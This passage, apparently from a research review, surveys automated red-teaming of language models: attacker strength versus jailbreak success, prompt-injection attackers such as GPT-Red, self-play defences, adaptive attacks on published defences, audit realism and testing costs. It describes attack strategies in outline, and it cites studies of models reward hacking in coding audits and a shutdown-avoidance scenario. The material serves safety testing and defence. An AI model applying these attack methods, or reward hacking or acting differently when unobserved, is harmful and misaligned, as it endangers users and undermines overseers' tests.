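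The main drawback was that the attackers settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request during training, much as Perez and colleagues' Gopher attacker kept returning to the word "invisible". Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies. One slightly increased variety but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They also trained a defender against the 14B attacker. The defender's failure rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, but on a collection of jailbreaks written in a different style it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of framings may explain the difference.

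Training an attacker on one set of goals may not carry over to others. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), a team at NVIDIA tried to build an attacker that could take any goal described in ordinary language, including goals absent from its training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary safety-trained model, with the same type of reinforcement learning. Its ASR rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goals used in training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new kinds, although another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on those.

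Part of this drop comes from the measurement. A model judged the familiar goals, while fixed programs checked the new ones and could miss a success that took an unexpected form. For some new goals, the system that prepared the attacker's instructions had changed the goal so much that the attacker pursued something the program did not check for. But for other goals the attack success rate peaked early in training and then declined, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised. Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attacker only against Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, so they don't show that an attacker of this size could succeed against a much stronger target.

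These results are somewhat dated, since no target in the jailbreak studies described here is newer than the first half of 2025 and many are from 2023 or 2024. Newer models are more capable, and developers increasingly surround them with separate filters that a benchmark score does not reflect. The finding that weak attackers fall behind will probably hold, but the 69% at equal ability and the 91% against GPT-4.1 are not safe estimates for a current model. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones, so a tester would probably have to retrain a specialized attacker for each generation. Some developers train their own attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

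### What weaker attackers do badly

A weaker attacker has a lower ASR, but a tester also needs to know why. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed the attacker while keeping the method and target the same. The method, GALA, keeps a written record of how the conversation is going, chooses a tactic for the next turn and learns from earlier attempts. Each attempt lasts up to five turns, and the attacker gets a second attempt if it judges that the first one failed.

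GALA had an attack success rate of 87% against Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 72B as the attacker, but only 51% with GPT-3.5, which reasons less well. The same change of attacker lowered the success rate of GOAT, a simpler method, from 80% to 34%. The better method therefore partly compensated for the weaker attacker, but GPT-3.5 with GALA still did much worse than Qwen with GOAT.

Chen and colleagues identified two main weaknesses, the first of which was that GPT-3.5 misread the target's replies. It underestimated its progress and sometimes recorded partial compliance as a refusal, especially when a reply was long or complicated. In the help-desk example, a weak attacker might mistake the reply that gave away the PIN's first digit for a refusal and abandon an approach that was working.

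The second weakness was that GPT-3.5, even with a suitable tactic, often wrote prompts so direct and detailed that the target could easily recognise the harmful aim. Its successful attacks also varied less. When GPT-3.5 replaced Qwen, GOAT's score on a measure of how much successful attacks differ in meaning fell from 0.19 to 0.10, while GALA's fell only from 0.24 to 0.22. A weak attacker can therefore find fewer failures, and in fewer ways, depending on how much the method helps it.

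Chen and colleagues chose Qwen partly because it had weaker safety restrictions, so some of the 36-point difference between it and GPT-3.5 may come from GPT-3.5's safety restrictions on writing attacks rather than its reasoning. They also describe GPT-3.5's mistakes without reporting how often each one occurred.

A strong attacker can mistake a failed attempt for a success. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen retry each goal until it labeled an attempt successful, the ASR reached only 91%, because the separate judge rejected some of those successes. An attacker that stops at a false success doesn't use its remaining attempts. A tester can avoid this by letting an outside judge or a program decide when to stop.

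### What a low attack success rate proves

A weak attacker produces a low ASR against almost any target, yet testers often treat a low ASR as evidence that the target is robust. Suppose two targets each have an ASR of 14%. The first resists attack as well as Llama 3 8B did, and the tester used an attacker as capable as the target. The second is a typical target with an exam score of 0.85, and the tester used an attacker with a score of 0.56. Both results fit Panfilov and colleagues' curves. If the attacker were as capable as the second target, that target's ASR would rise to about 69%.

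A weak attacker can miss failures, but any confirmed failure it finds is real. That failure may also be more worrying than one that takes a strong attacker to find, since more people could produce it. Weak attackers are therefore useful for finding problems, but when they find none, that is poor evidence that the target is safe.

A weak attacker can reasonably stand in for the people and tools a deployed model will face if the tester wants to estimate harm from casual misuse over the next few months. It does not work as a longer-term measure, because anyone can download a stronger open-weight model when one appears. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest systems already in use whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

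Keeping the same attacker for several generations of a model causes a related mistake. Suppose a developer tests each release with an attacker whose exam score is 0.62. If the target's exam score rises from 0.62 to 0.85, the median line predicts that the ASR will fall from 69% to 20%. The developer might credit new safety training for the drop, even though the ASR would have changed little if the attacker had improved along with the target. The same problem arises with human testers. Panfilov and colleagues assign them an exam score of 0.898 and forecast that their success will decline as models pass that level, although this assumes that an exam score measures what makes a person good at attacking models.

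To tell whether a low ASR reflects a weak attacker or a robust target, a tester can use several attackers of increasing ability. If the ASR rises steeply with ability, a still stronger attacker would probably find more failures, and the highest ASR so far is a lower bound. If the ASR stays low across a wide range of ability, as it did for Llama 2 7B, robustness is the better explanation. At least one attacker should have been trained for the task, since a small specialist can be much better at attacking than its general ability suggests. The tester should also confirm that each attacker can break another target about as capable as the one under test, because success against much weaker models doesn't show that the attacker could expose a failure in this one.

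### Whether the target notices the test

A target that recognises a jailbreak attempt and refuses has done what its developer wanted. An open-ended audit, however, measures how the target behaves in ordinary use, and its results can be wrong if the target notices the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. A clumsy auditor can reveal the test by including an implausible company, invented software tools or code that no real project would contain.

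Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a model could tell audits from real use. A judge model reads one transcript from an audit and one from a real user's session, and has to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, so a judge that could only guess would produce a rate of 50%.

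The audits used Petri with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The auditor set up programming tasks with a test that the code could not pass and told the target to leave the test alone. This gave the target a chance to reward hack, which here means making the work look successful without solving the problem. Across 50 audits, the realism win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use system prompts, tool definitions and program code from real deployments.

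The same auditor thus produced much more convincing tests once it no longer had to invent everything itself. The auditor's ability also mattered on ordinary programming tasks, where the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 built more realistic audits than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The real materials helped both models. This comparison covered only three kinds of task with a few audits each, but its result is consistent with a warning from Petri's developers about weak auditors.

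Kissane and colleagues found that making audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 engaged in reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, did so slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Recognising a test may have little effect on this behaviour. Or a target may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and a win rate of 32.8% still leaves many audits easy to spot. The experiment shows how to make audits harder to recognise, but it is still unknown how much recognition distorts the results.

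Some scenarios look like tests however well the auditor builds them. In one, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With the real materials alone, the realism win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version brought it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of genuine conversations that involved harmful requests, so even a perfect imitation of one might score well below 50%.

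The realism win rate also depends heavily on which model acts as the judge and which real transcripts the audits compete against, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable. Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 real transcripts in each comparison set, and their approach did not improve audits based on ordinary chat. To compare two auditors, a tester should give them the same scenarios and materials, then score both with the same judge. If the weaker auditor has a lower realism win rate and finds less misbehaviour, the tester can't assume the target behaved well, because the target may have recognised more of the tests.

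## Attackers built from the target's own family

A developer that wants to train a strong attacker usually has to start from one of its own models. It can pay to use a rival's best model but can't retrain it, and the open-weight models it could retrain are often weaker than its own. An unrelated attacker may therefore be less capable. Several research teams, including one at OpenAI, have instead built the attacker from the target's own family and trained the two against each other.

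### What a relative has to offer

The main reasons to use an attacker from the target's own family are capability, access and familiarity. A close relative of a new model is similar to it in capability, so it avoids the steep loss of effectiveness that occurs when weak attackers are used against strong targets.

With access to the target before release, a developer can let its attacker query the target many times, show it what the target did at each step, and train it on the attempts that worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much inside knowledge can add. One defence tested in the paper was MELON, which guards against prompt injection by running an agent a second time without the user's real request and raising an alarm if the agent repeats the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON,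 and 95% of the time when the model writing the attacks had full information about how MELON worked.

Familiarity is the possibility that an attacker from the target's own family may be better at producing prompts that persuade the target, because the two models had similar training. Kour and colleagues compared four models and found hints of this effect, but the comparison was too small to establish it.

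An unrelated attacker could have some of these advantages too. A developer can give it the same access to the target, and the information about MELON would have helped a model from any family. A rival's frontier model may match the target's capability, though the developer can only prompt that model. Only familiarity strictly requires an attacker from the target's family, and it is the advantage with the least evidence.

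### One model in both roles

Self-play is training in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. It is best known from programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to safety training through Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both sides.

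Each round starts with a simple request, either harmful or harmless. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. The same model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender loses points for harmful replies and for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything. The attacker gains the points the defender loses.

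Liu and colleagues support this design with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. A reward model gives each reply a score r between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The attacker tries to make the average score as low as possible and the defender tries to make it as high as possible:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average of r(prompt, reply)

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender must then average at least 0, because it could get 0 by refusing everything. If the replies to any prompt averaged below 0, the attacker would do better by sending only that prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium. The defender therefore answers every prompt safely.

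"Safely" here means whatever the reward model scores at 0 or above. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The theorem also holds for two separate models, so it gives no reason to use one model for both roles.

The experiments show that an opponent that keeps learning is useful. Qwen 2.5 14B originally gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak collection. Self-play reduced this to 37.2%, while training on a fixed set of attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. On DAN, another collection of jailbreaks, the two methods gave nearly the same result (10.6% and 10.4%). Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks from self-play.

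Liu and colleagues compared self-play only with fixed opponents, not with a separate attacker that also kept learning. Their results therefore support using an opponent that learns, but provide little evidence about the effect of sharing weights.

Self-play, in which each game is one prompt and one reply, also left the 14B model vulnerable to attacks that span a conversation. After training, PAIR, which also attacks with single prompts, succeeded about half as often (10.8%, down from 21.8%), but X-Teaming, which plans attacks over a whole conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. X-Teaming used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan its attacks and a larger Qwen model to carry them out, so even a partly related attacker found many failures once it could hold a conversation.

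### A separate attacker that learns with the defender

Sharing weights between the attacker and defender can also make the two roles interfere with each other. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue that training a model to attack could weaken it as a defender, while training it to refuse could stop it from writing attacks. Their system, AdvGame, gives each role its own model. In the Qwen experiments, both models start as Qwen 2.5 7B and then learn separately. In the Llama experiments, the attacker is a version of Llama with its refusals removed, because the ordinary version would not write attacks.

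AdvGame also changes the rewards, so that the attacker gains by getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If the attacker instead gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The judge compares two replies and picks the better one, because Paulus and colleagues consider such comparisons more reliable than scoring each reply separately.

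The table shows how often versions of Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful replies to three fixed collections of attacks:

| Version of the defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO, a training method that uses separate scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
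| Main version with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Main version, but with replies scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

The main version of AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam, but separate weights may account for little of the difference. The GRPO version, which is the most like Self-RedTeam, was only two points better on HarmBench, and even it had different rewards and a different judge as well as separate weights.

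The fixed attacker learned to produce attacks in the right format but not to make them more effective. With this attacker, AdvGame still achieved more than four fifths of its improvement over the original model on each collection. In this experiment, switching the judge from comparisons to separate scores hurt the results more than fixing the attacker did. A defender trained against a stronger attacker might show a larger advantage against attacks that adapt to it, but Paulus and colleagues report results only on fixed collections for this comparison.

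After training, both defenders also answered fewer of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The Qwen defender's rate fell from 100% to 94.4% and the Llama defender's from 98.8% to 69.9%, so some of the Llama defender's apparent robustness may come from refusing too much.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project. OpenAI built this attacker mainly to find prompt injections and keeps it for internal use. OpenAI started with the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained them with reinforcement learning, using roughly as much computing power as it uses for that stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues give no absolute figure, but they call it the largest published training run of this kind for safety.

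One round of training works as follows:

1. The system chooses a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defender models to do it.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as a single email or web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies what the defender did and revises the draft. It can do this repeatedly within a limit.
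4. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender does the task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

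The defenders included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, so GPT-Red began training with the same weights as one of its targets. The rewards also discourage leniency, since the attacker gets no reward for holding back.

#### Why several defenders helped

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem when they trained one attacker and one defender together, even though their defender kept learning. Self-RedTeam kept its attacks varied with a single opponent, but only when the model could reason privately before each move. So a defender that learns is not always enough to keep the attacks varied.

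This happens because the attacker is rewarded for success and not for variety. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different type of attack. An attacker that always uses the same type succeeds in a third of its rounds. An attacker that first probes the defender to find out which type works can succeed in every round. If one type worked on all three defenders, the attacker would gain nothing by learning others. This is why Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different types of attack.

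Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then replaying the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. Many attacks did not carry over, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. They give no figures for the earlier collapse with one defender, so the size of the improvement is unknown. All the defenders they name are OpenAI models. Training against them rewards GPT-Red for exploiting differences within one family, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen attacks that GPT-Red tries, so adding more defenders won't help if it never tries a whole type of attack.

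#### Results against people and other models

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of the 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

The 13% looks like the average success rate of individual human attacks on GPT-5.1, and is probably not the share of scenarios that people could break between them. In the original competition, participants broke even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios. When Nasr and colleagues pooled the efforts of human testers on a selection of scenarios and defences, people succeeded in every case and an automated search in 69%. GPT-Red may well be stronger than that search. Its 84% shows that it beats a typical human attack, but it may not beat a large group of people who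 can each try something different. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

The comparison also helps separate the effects of access and training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote attacks without testing them on the target. It did much better when it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red, which had also trained for the task, did better still. In another test, on ten data-theft tasks against an OpenAI coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

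None of these tests includes an equally capable attacker from another family with the same training and access, so they don't show whether familiarity contributed. One technique GPT-Red discovered uses text that imitates the target's private reasoning. This looks like a product of familiarity, but the technique worked on a wide range of models, and another research team discovered it independently.

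### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model when the study appeared, and then used GPT-Red to test it. In the competition scenarios, less than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed against 0.05% of direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the target as its user.

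Both figures are averages over attempts, so the attack success rate (ASR) over many attempts could be much higher. But OpenAI ran the competition test without the additional safeguards that protect its products, which would make the model look more vulnerable than it is in use.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 had been trained on attacks by the same attacker. Suppose a target has 100 failures and its attacker can find 60 of them. Training on the attacks removes 57 of those 60. When the attacker tests the target again, it finds three failures instead of 60, an apparent improvement of 95%. But 43 failures remain, so the real improvement is 57%. The attacker's coverage has also fallen from 60% to about 7% (3 ÷ 43), which makes it a much worse test than before.

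The example assumes that training fixes only failures that the attacker found. In practice, a model that learns to ignore some malicious instructions may also learn to ignore others. OpenAI looked for this broader improvement by keeping certain attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | New to GPT-5.6 | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
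| The more successful half of a set of attacks | GPT-Red | The attacks | No |
| Separate sets of tasks, including all agentic coding | OpenAI's automated testing | The tasks and attacks | Not stated |
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red | The scenarios | Yes |
| Competition scenarios | Human participants | The scenarios and the attackers | No |

In the first two tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. The tests included attacks that OpenAI had chosen because they had worked well before, which helps explain why these results look much worse than the failure rate of under 4%. Wallace and colleagues also say that errors in labelling and scoring prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. The results on coding tasks are good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar work, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to an attacker that used different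 strategies.

The human attacks are more direct evidence on that question. After correcting one grading error, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. But people had written these attacks against older models, and OpenAI only replayed them. In the competition, attacks found on vulnerable models seldom worked on robust ones. A new model could therefore resist the whole collection and still fail against the same people if they could study it and try again.

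#### Attackers that adapt

Nasr and colleagues show how large the difference between replayed and adaptive attacks can be. They tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They designed or adjusted their attacks for each defence and used plenty of computing power. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Three of the 12 were models trained on attacks, as GPT-5.6 was. Meta SecAlign failed against 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test of AI agents but 96% of the adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers failed on every goal in HarmBench, and StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. A good result against a fixed collection of attacks, even one written by people, is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

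Nasr and colleagues allow for one exception. In image recognition research, training has made models meaningfully robust when the attacker kept searching for new attacks throughout the process, but only against the kinds of attack the attacker searched for.

GPT-5.6 fits this exception only partly. The defenders trained alongside GPT-Red faced an attacker that kept adapting to them. But OpenAI says GPT-Red had finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6, so it never adapted to GPT-5.6's improvements. In this respect, GPT-5.6's training was more like training against a fixed attacker, although GPT-Red is far stronger and more varied than the attackers used to train most earlier defences.

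The test in the competition scenarios is still more demanding than the tests that Meta SecAlign originally passed. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise attacks that failed, but it rarely succeeded. This makes GPT-5.6 a hard target for at least one strong, adaptive attacker. GPT-5.6 may be vulnerable to kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate. None of the tests in the table can settle this, because none gives a different attacker the chance to adapt.

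AdvGame provides a small example of what such a test can find. Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen defender with its own training partner and with three methods that had played no part in its training:

| Attack | ASR against the original Qwen | ASR against the AdvGame defender |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

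PAIR and TAP were slightly less successful than AdvGame's own attacker, the model's training partner, so testing with the training partner did not hide a weakness to them. All three write ordinary, readable prompts. GCG uses the target's parameters to search for strings of text that may be meaningless to a person, and it succeeded more than twice as often as the training partner. Paulus and colleagues had not designed their defence for such strings. The training had protected the model well against unfamiliar attackers that write readable prompts, but less well against GCG's different method. If GPT-5.6 is similar, testers may learn less by replacing GPT-Red with another model that writes similar prompts than by changing the method of attack.

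A low success rate may reflect a robust target or an attacker that has fallen behind. A developer could check which by training the attacker further against the finished target. If GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 rose quickly from under 4%, the original result would reflect GPT-Red's limits more than GPT-5.6's robustness. If it stayed low after substantial training, the case for robustness would be stronger, at least for the kinds of attack GPT-Red can discover. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, which would make this comparison possible.

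To test for other kinds of attack, a developer needs attackers whose methods and results were not used to train the target. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that expert humans and external testers used a variety of approaches to look for gaps in the model's safeguards. It also reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. This work could find failures that GPT-Red misses, but a universal jailbreak is a different threat from an instruction hidden in an email. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images, so its low success rate against GPT-5.6 is weak evidence of how well the model would resist attacks of those kinds.

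Once a developer trains the target on an outside tester's attacks, those attacks lose much of their value as a test, as GPT-Red's did. To fix what the tester found and still have a fair test for the next model, the developer can hold back some of the attacks from training and ask the tester to search again with a method the target has not trained against.

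## What a cheaper attacker saves

Few testers could afford to train an attacker like GPT-Red, which used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for a production model. Most pay a developer for each token that an existing model reads or writes, or run an open-weight model on rented chips. They can't choose a cheaper target, because it has to be the model they want to test, so a cheaper attacker reduces only part of the bill. It may also find fewer failures for each dollar spent.

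### The cost of one conversation

Developers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). The cost of a test is the sum of this amount for the attacker, the target and the judge:

tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

Much of the cost of a long conversation comes from the model reading its input. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so each request must include the whole history, and the tester pays for the early messages again on each turn.

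Suppose that an attacker and a target talk for 20 turns. The attacker starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions. In each turn it writes 1,100 tokens of private reasoning, which it doesn't reread later, and a 400-token message. The target replies with 600 tokens. The attacker then reads 2,000 tokens in the first turn and 21,000 in the last, while the target reads 400 in the first and 19,400 in the last. At $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the costs are:

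| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 230,000 | 30,000 | $0.92 + $0.60 = $1.52 |
| Target | 198,000 | 12,000 | $0.79 + $0.24 = $1.03 |
| Both | 428,000 | 42,000 | $2.55 |

An attacker at half the price would cost $0.76 and reduce the total by 30%. One at a twentieth of the price would cost about $0.08 and reduce it by 57%. Even a free attacker would save only 60%, because the target would still cost $1.03.

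Shorter conversations also save money. With the same message lengths, 10 turns cost $0.88, 20 turns cost $2.55 and 30 turns, Petri's default limit, cost $5.03. Lowering the limit from 30 turns to 20 saves about half, but the test misses any failure that appears only after turn 20.

### Current prices and caching

These price ratios are realistic. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, half the price of Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50, a fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Using it as the attacker in the example would reduce the total by 58%, barely more than using an attacker at a twentieth of the price. Its price rises fivefold on longer prompts, which could matter in an audit with many tool results.

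Prices change quickly. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched its most expensive current models at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous versions. The percentages in the example depend only on the ratio between the attacker's price and the target's, so they would not change if both prices fell by the same proportion.

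The example also assumes that the tester pays full price for every token reread. With prompt caching, the developer stores the text a model has already processed and charges less when the next request repeats it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 0.05 times the normal price to reread it. In the 20-turn test, the attacker stores 21,000 tokens and rereads 209,000, so its input cost falls from $0.92 to about $0.15. The target's input cost falls from $0.79 to about $0.13. Caching doesn't change the cost of output.

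| Attacker's price relative to Opus 5.5 | Cost without caching | Saving | Cost with caching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $2.55 | | $1.12 | |
| Half | $1.79 | 30% | $0.75 | 33% |
| A twentieth | $1.11 | 57% | $0.41 | 63% |
| Free | $1.03 | 60% | $0.37 | 67% |

Caching alone saves almost as much as switching to an attacker at a twentieth of the price, and it doesn't weaken the attacker, so a tester should turn it on before considering a cheaper attacker. With caching on, a cheaper attacker can save a slightly larger percentage of the cost, because the attacker writes more than the target and caching doesn't reduce the cost of writing. But the dollar saving from the twentieth-price attacker falls from $1.44 to $0.71 per conversation. The calculation assumes that each turn begins within five minutes of the last, before the stored text expires, and that the cheaper attackers offer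 the same discounts.

### Judges, hidden reasoning and expensive targets

The example leaves out the cost of the judge. A judge at the same token prices adds about $0.13 if it reads the finished 20,000-token conversation once, with 3,000 tokens of scoring instructions, and writes 2,000 tokens. Without caching, this reduces the most that a cheaper attacker can save from 60% to 57%. A judge that scores every turn costs far more, because it too may reread the history each time.

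The target may also reason privately before it replies, and the tester pays for that reasoning as output. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, the target would cost $1.83 instead of $1.03, and a free attacker would save only 45% of the total cost, still excluding the judge.

The price of the target has a larger effect. If the target is Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, and the attacker is Opus 5.5, even a free attacker would save no more than 42% of the total cost. If the target is Haiku 5.5, the target costs less than $0.03 and the Opus attacker accounts for 98% of the total, so a cheaper attacker could save nearly all of it. Cheaper attackers save the smallest share in tests of the most expensive models, where the evidence on capability suggests a weak attacker loses the most.

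### Published costs

Among researchers who report their spending, the attacker's share varies widely with the method. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, which explores prompt-injection strategies with a strong model and stores what it learns. During exploration, the attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, read about 78 million tokens, roughly ten times as many as the targets. The attacker cost about $115 and the targets about $20, so the attacker accounted for 85% of the total. An attacker at a twentieth of the price would have cut the total by about 81%, provided it could do the same work. The researchers point out that with a Claude Code subscription, the out-of-pocket cost of model use falls to about $20, so a published cost may also depend on how the researchers paid.

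*AutoRISE* (2026) uses an AI agent to develop attack strategies. Its two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. Three judges scored every prompt and reply, which accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending, while generating the attacks cost almost nothing. A tester using this method would therefore save very little by switching to a cheaper attacker, but could save more on judging.

A cheaper judge may be adequate when the decision is narrow. *T-MAP* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use software tools, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort the agents' actions into four levels of success. On 96 examples, its ratings correlated at 0.94 with those of GPT-5.2 and at 0.83 with those of human annotators. These figures don't show that DeepSeek-V3.2 could score an open-ended audit on dozens of dimensions.

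Testers who run open-weight models themselves pay for machine time instead of tokens. In *AgenticRed* (2026), a program ran for five days, searching for better attack systems, with the attacker, target and judge each on its own graphics processor (GPU). The attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, needed an Nvidia H100, a more powerful chip than the target or the judge used. One search cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, of which only about $10 was for calls to GPT-5. The researchers consider the total an upper bound, because other users shared the machines. Still, anyone who rents a chip by the hour also pays for the time it sits idle, so a model that is free to download can be expensive to use as an attacker if the chip is often idle.

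| Study | What the money paid for | Cost | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Against Agent* | Exploring attack strategies | About $135 | Attacker |
| *AutoRISE* | Two searches for reusable attacks | $115.85 | Judges |
| *AgenticRed* | One search for a better attack system | $500–1,000 | Rented chips |

*AutoPI* compares four prompt-injection attackers on the same hardware by converting the tokens they generate into GPU time. Its own method, which has no separate attacker model, uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt. PIMiner uses about 14, because its attacker writes some 10,000 tokens per attempt. CtH uses 1.8 when it runs, but training it takes about 78 GPU-hours, which raises its total to at least 4.7 GPU-seconds per attempt. That figure implies spreading the training over roughly 97,000 attempts. Over 5,000 attempts, the training would add about 56 GPU-seconds to each. A small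 trained attacker therefore saves GPU time only if the tester runs it many times before a new target makes it obsolete. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the four methods, and it leaves out the GPU time spent reading input.

### Cost per finding

A cheap test is poor value if it finds nothing, so it is useful to measure the cost per finding, which is the total cost of a test divided by the number of failures it finds. If 100 of the 20-turn conversations cost $255 with the expensive attacker and 50 of them expose a failure, each finding costs $5.10.

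The cheaper attacker reaches the same cost per finding when its success rate falls by the same proportion as the cost:

break-even share of the success rate = cost with the cheaper attacker ÷ cost with the expensive one

To break even without caching, the attacker at a twentieth of the price must succeed 43% as often as the expensive one ($1.11 ÷ $2.55), and the attacker at half the price must succeed 70% as often. If the expensive attacker succeeds in 50% of conversations, the cheaper ones must succeed in about 22% and 35%. With caching, the break-even shares fall from 43% and 70% to 37% and 67%.

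A weak attacker can easily miss this mark. On Panfilov and colleagues' median line, the success rate drops from 69% to 20% for a much weaker attacker, which is 29% of the stronger attacker's rate. Each finding would then cost $5.54, compared with $3.70 for the expensive attacker, even though the weaker attacker's price per token is 95% lower. A small model trained to attack might do much better, but the tester would have to add the cost of training.

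The 43% figure assumes that every conversation runs to 20 turns. Many tests stop at the first success, so a strong attacker also saves money by finishing early. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports an average of 1.3 turns against Mistral Large and 4.7 against GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 average covers seven conversations, and the only failure used almost half of all the turns because it ran to the 15-turn limit. In the worked example, a success in the fifth turn costs $0.34 and a failure after 20 turns costs $2.55. If every success came in the fifth turn and the expensive attacker succeeded half the time, an attacker at one-twentieth of the price would need 57% of the expensive attacker's success rate, rather than 43%.

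Repeating attempts on the same goals also raises the success rate the cheaper attacker needs to break even, because a second success on a goal may reveal nothing new. One conversation with the expensive attacker costs as much as about 2.3 with the attacker priced at one-twentieth as much. Suppose every conversation runs to 20 turns and attempts are independent. To match a single attempt that succeeds half the time, 2.3 cheaper attempts must each succeed about 26% of the time, or 52% of the expensive attacker's rate. Real attempts by one attacker tend to fail on the same goals, so the required rate is probably higher.

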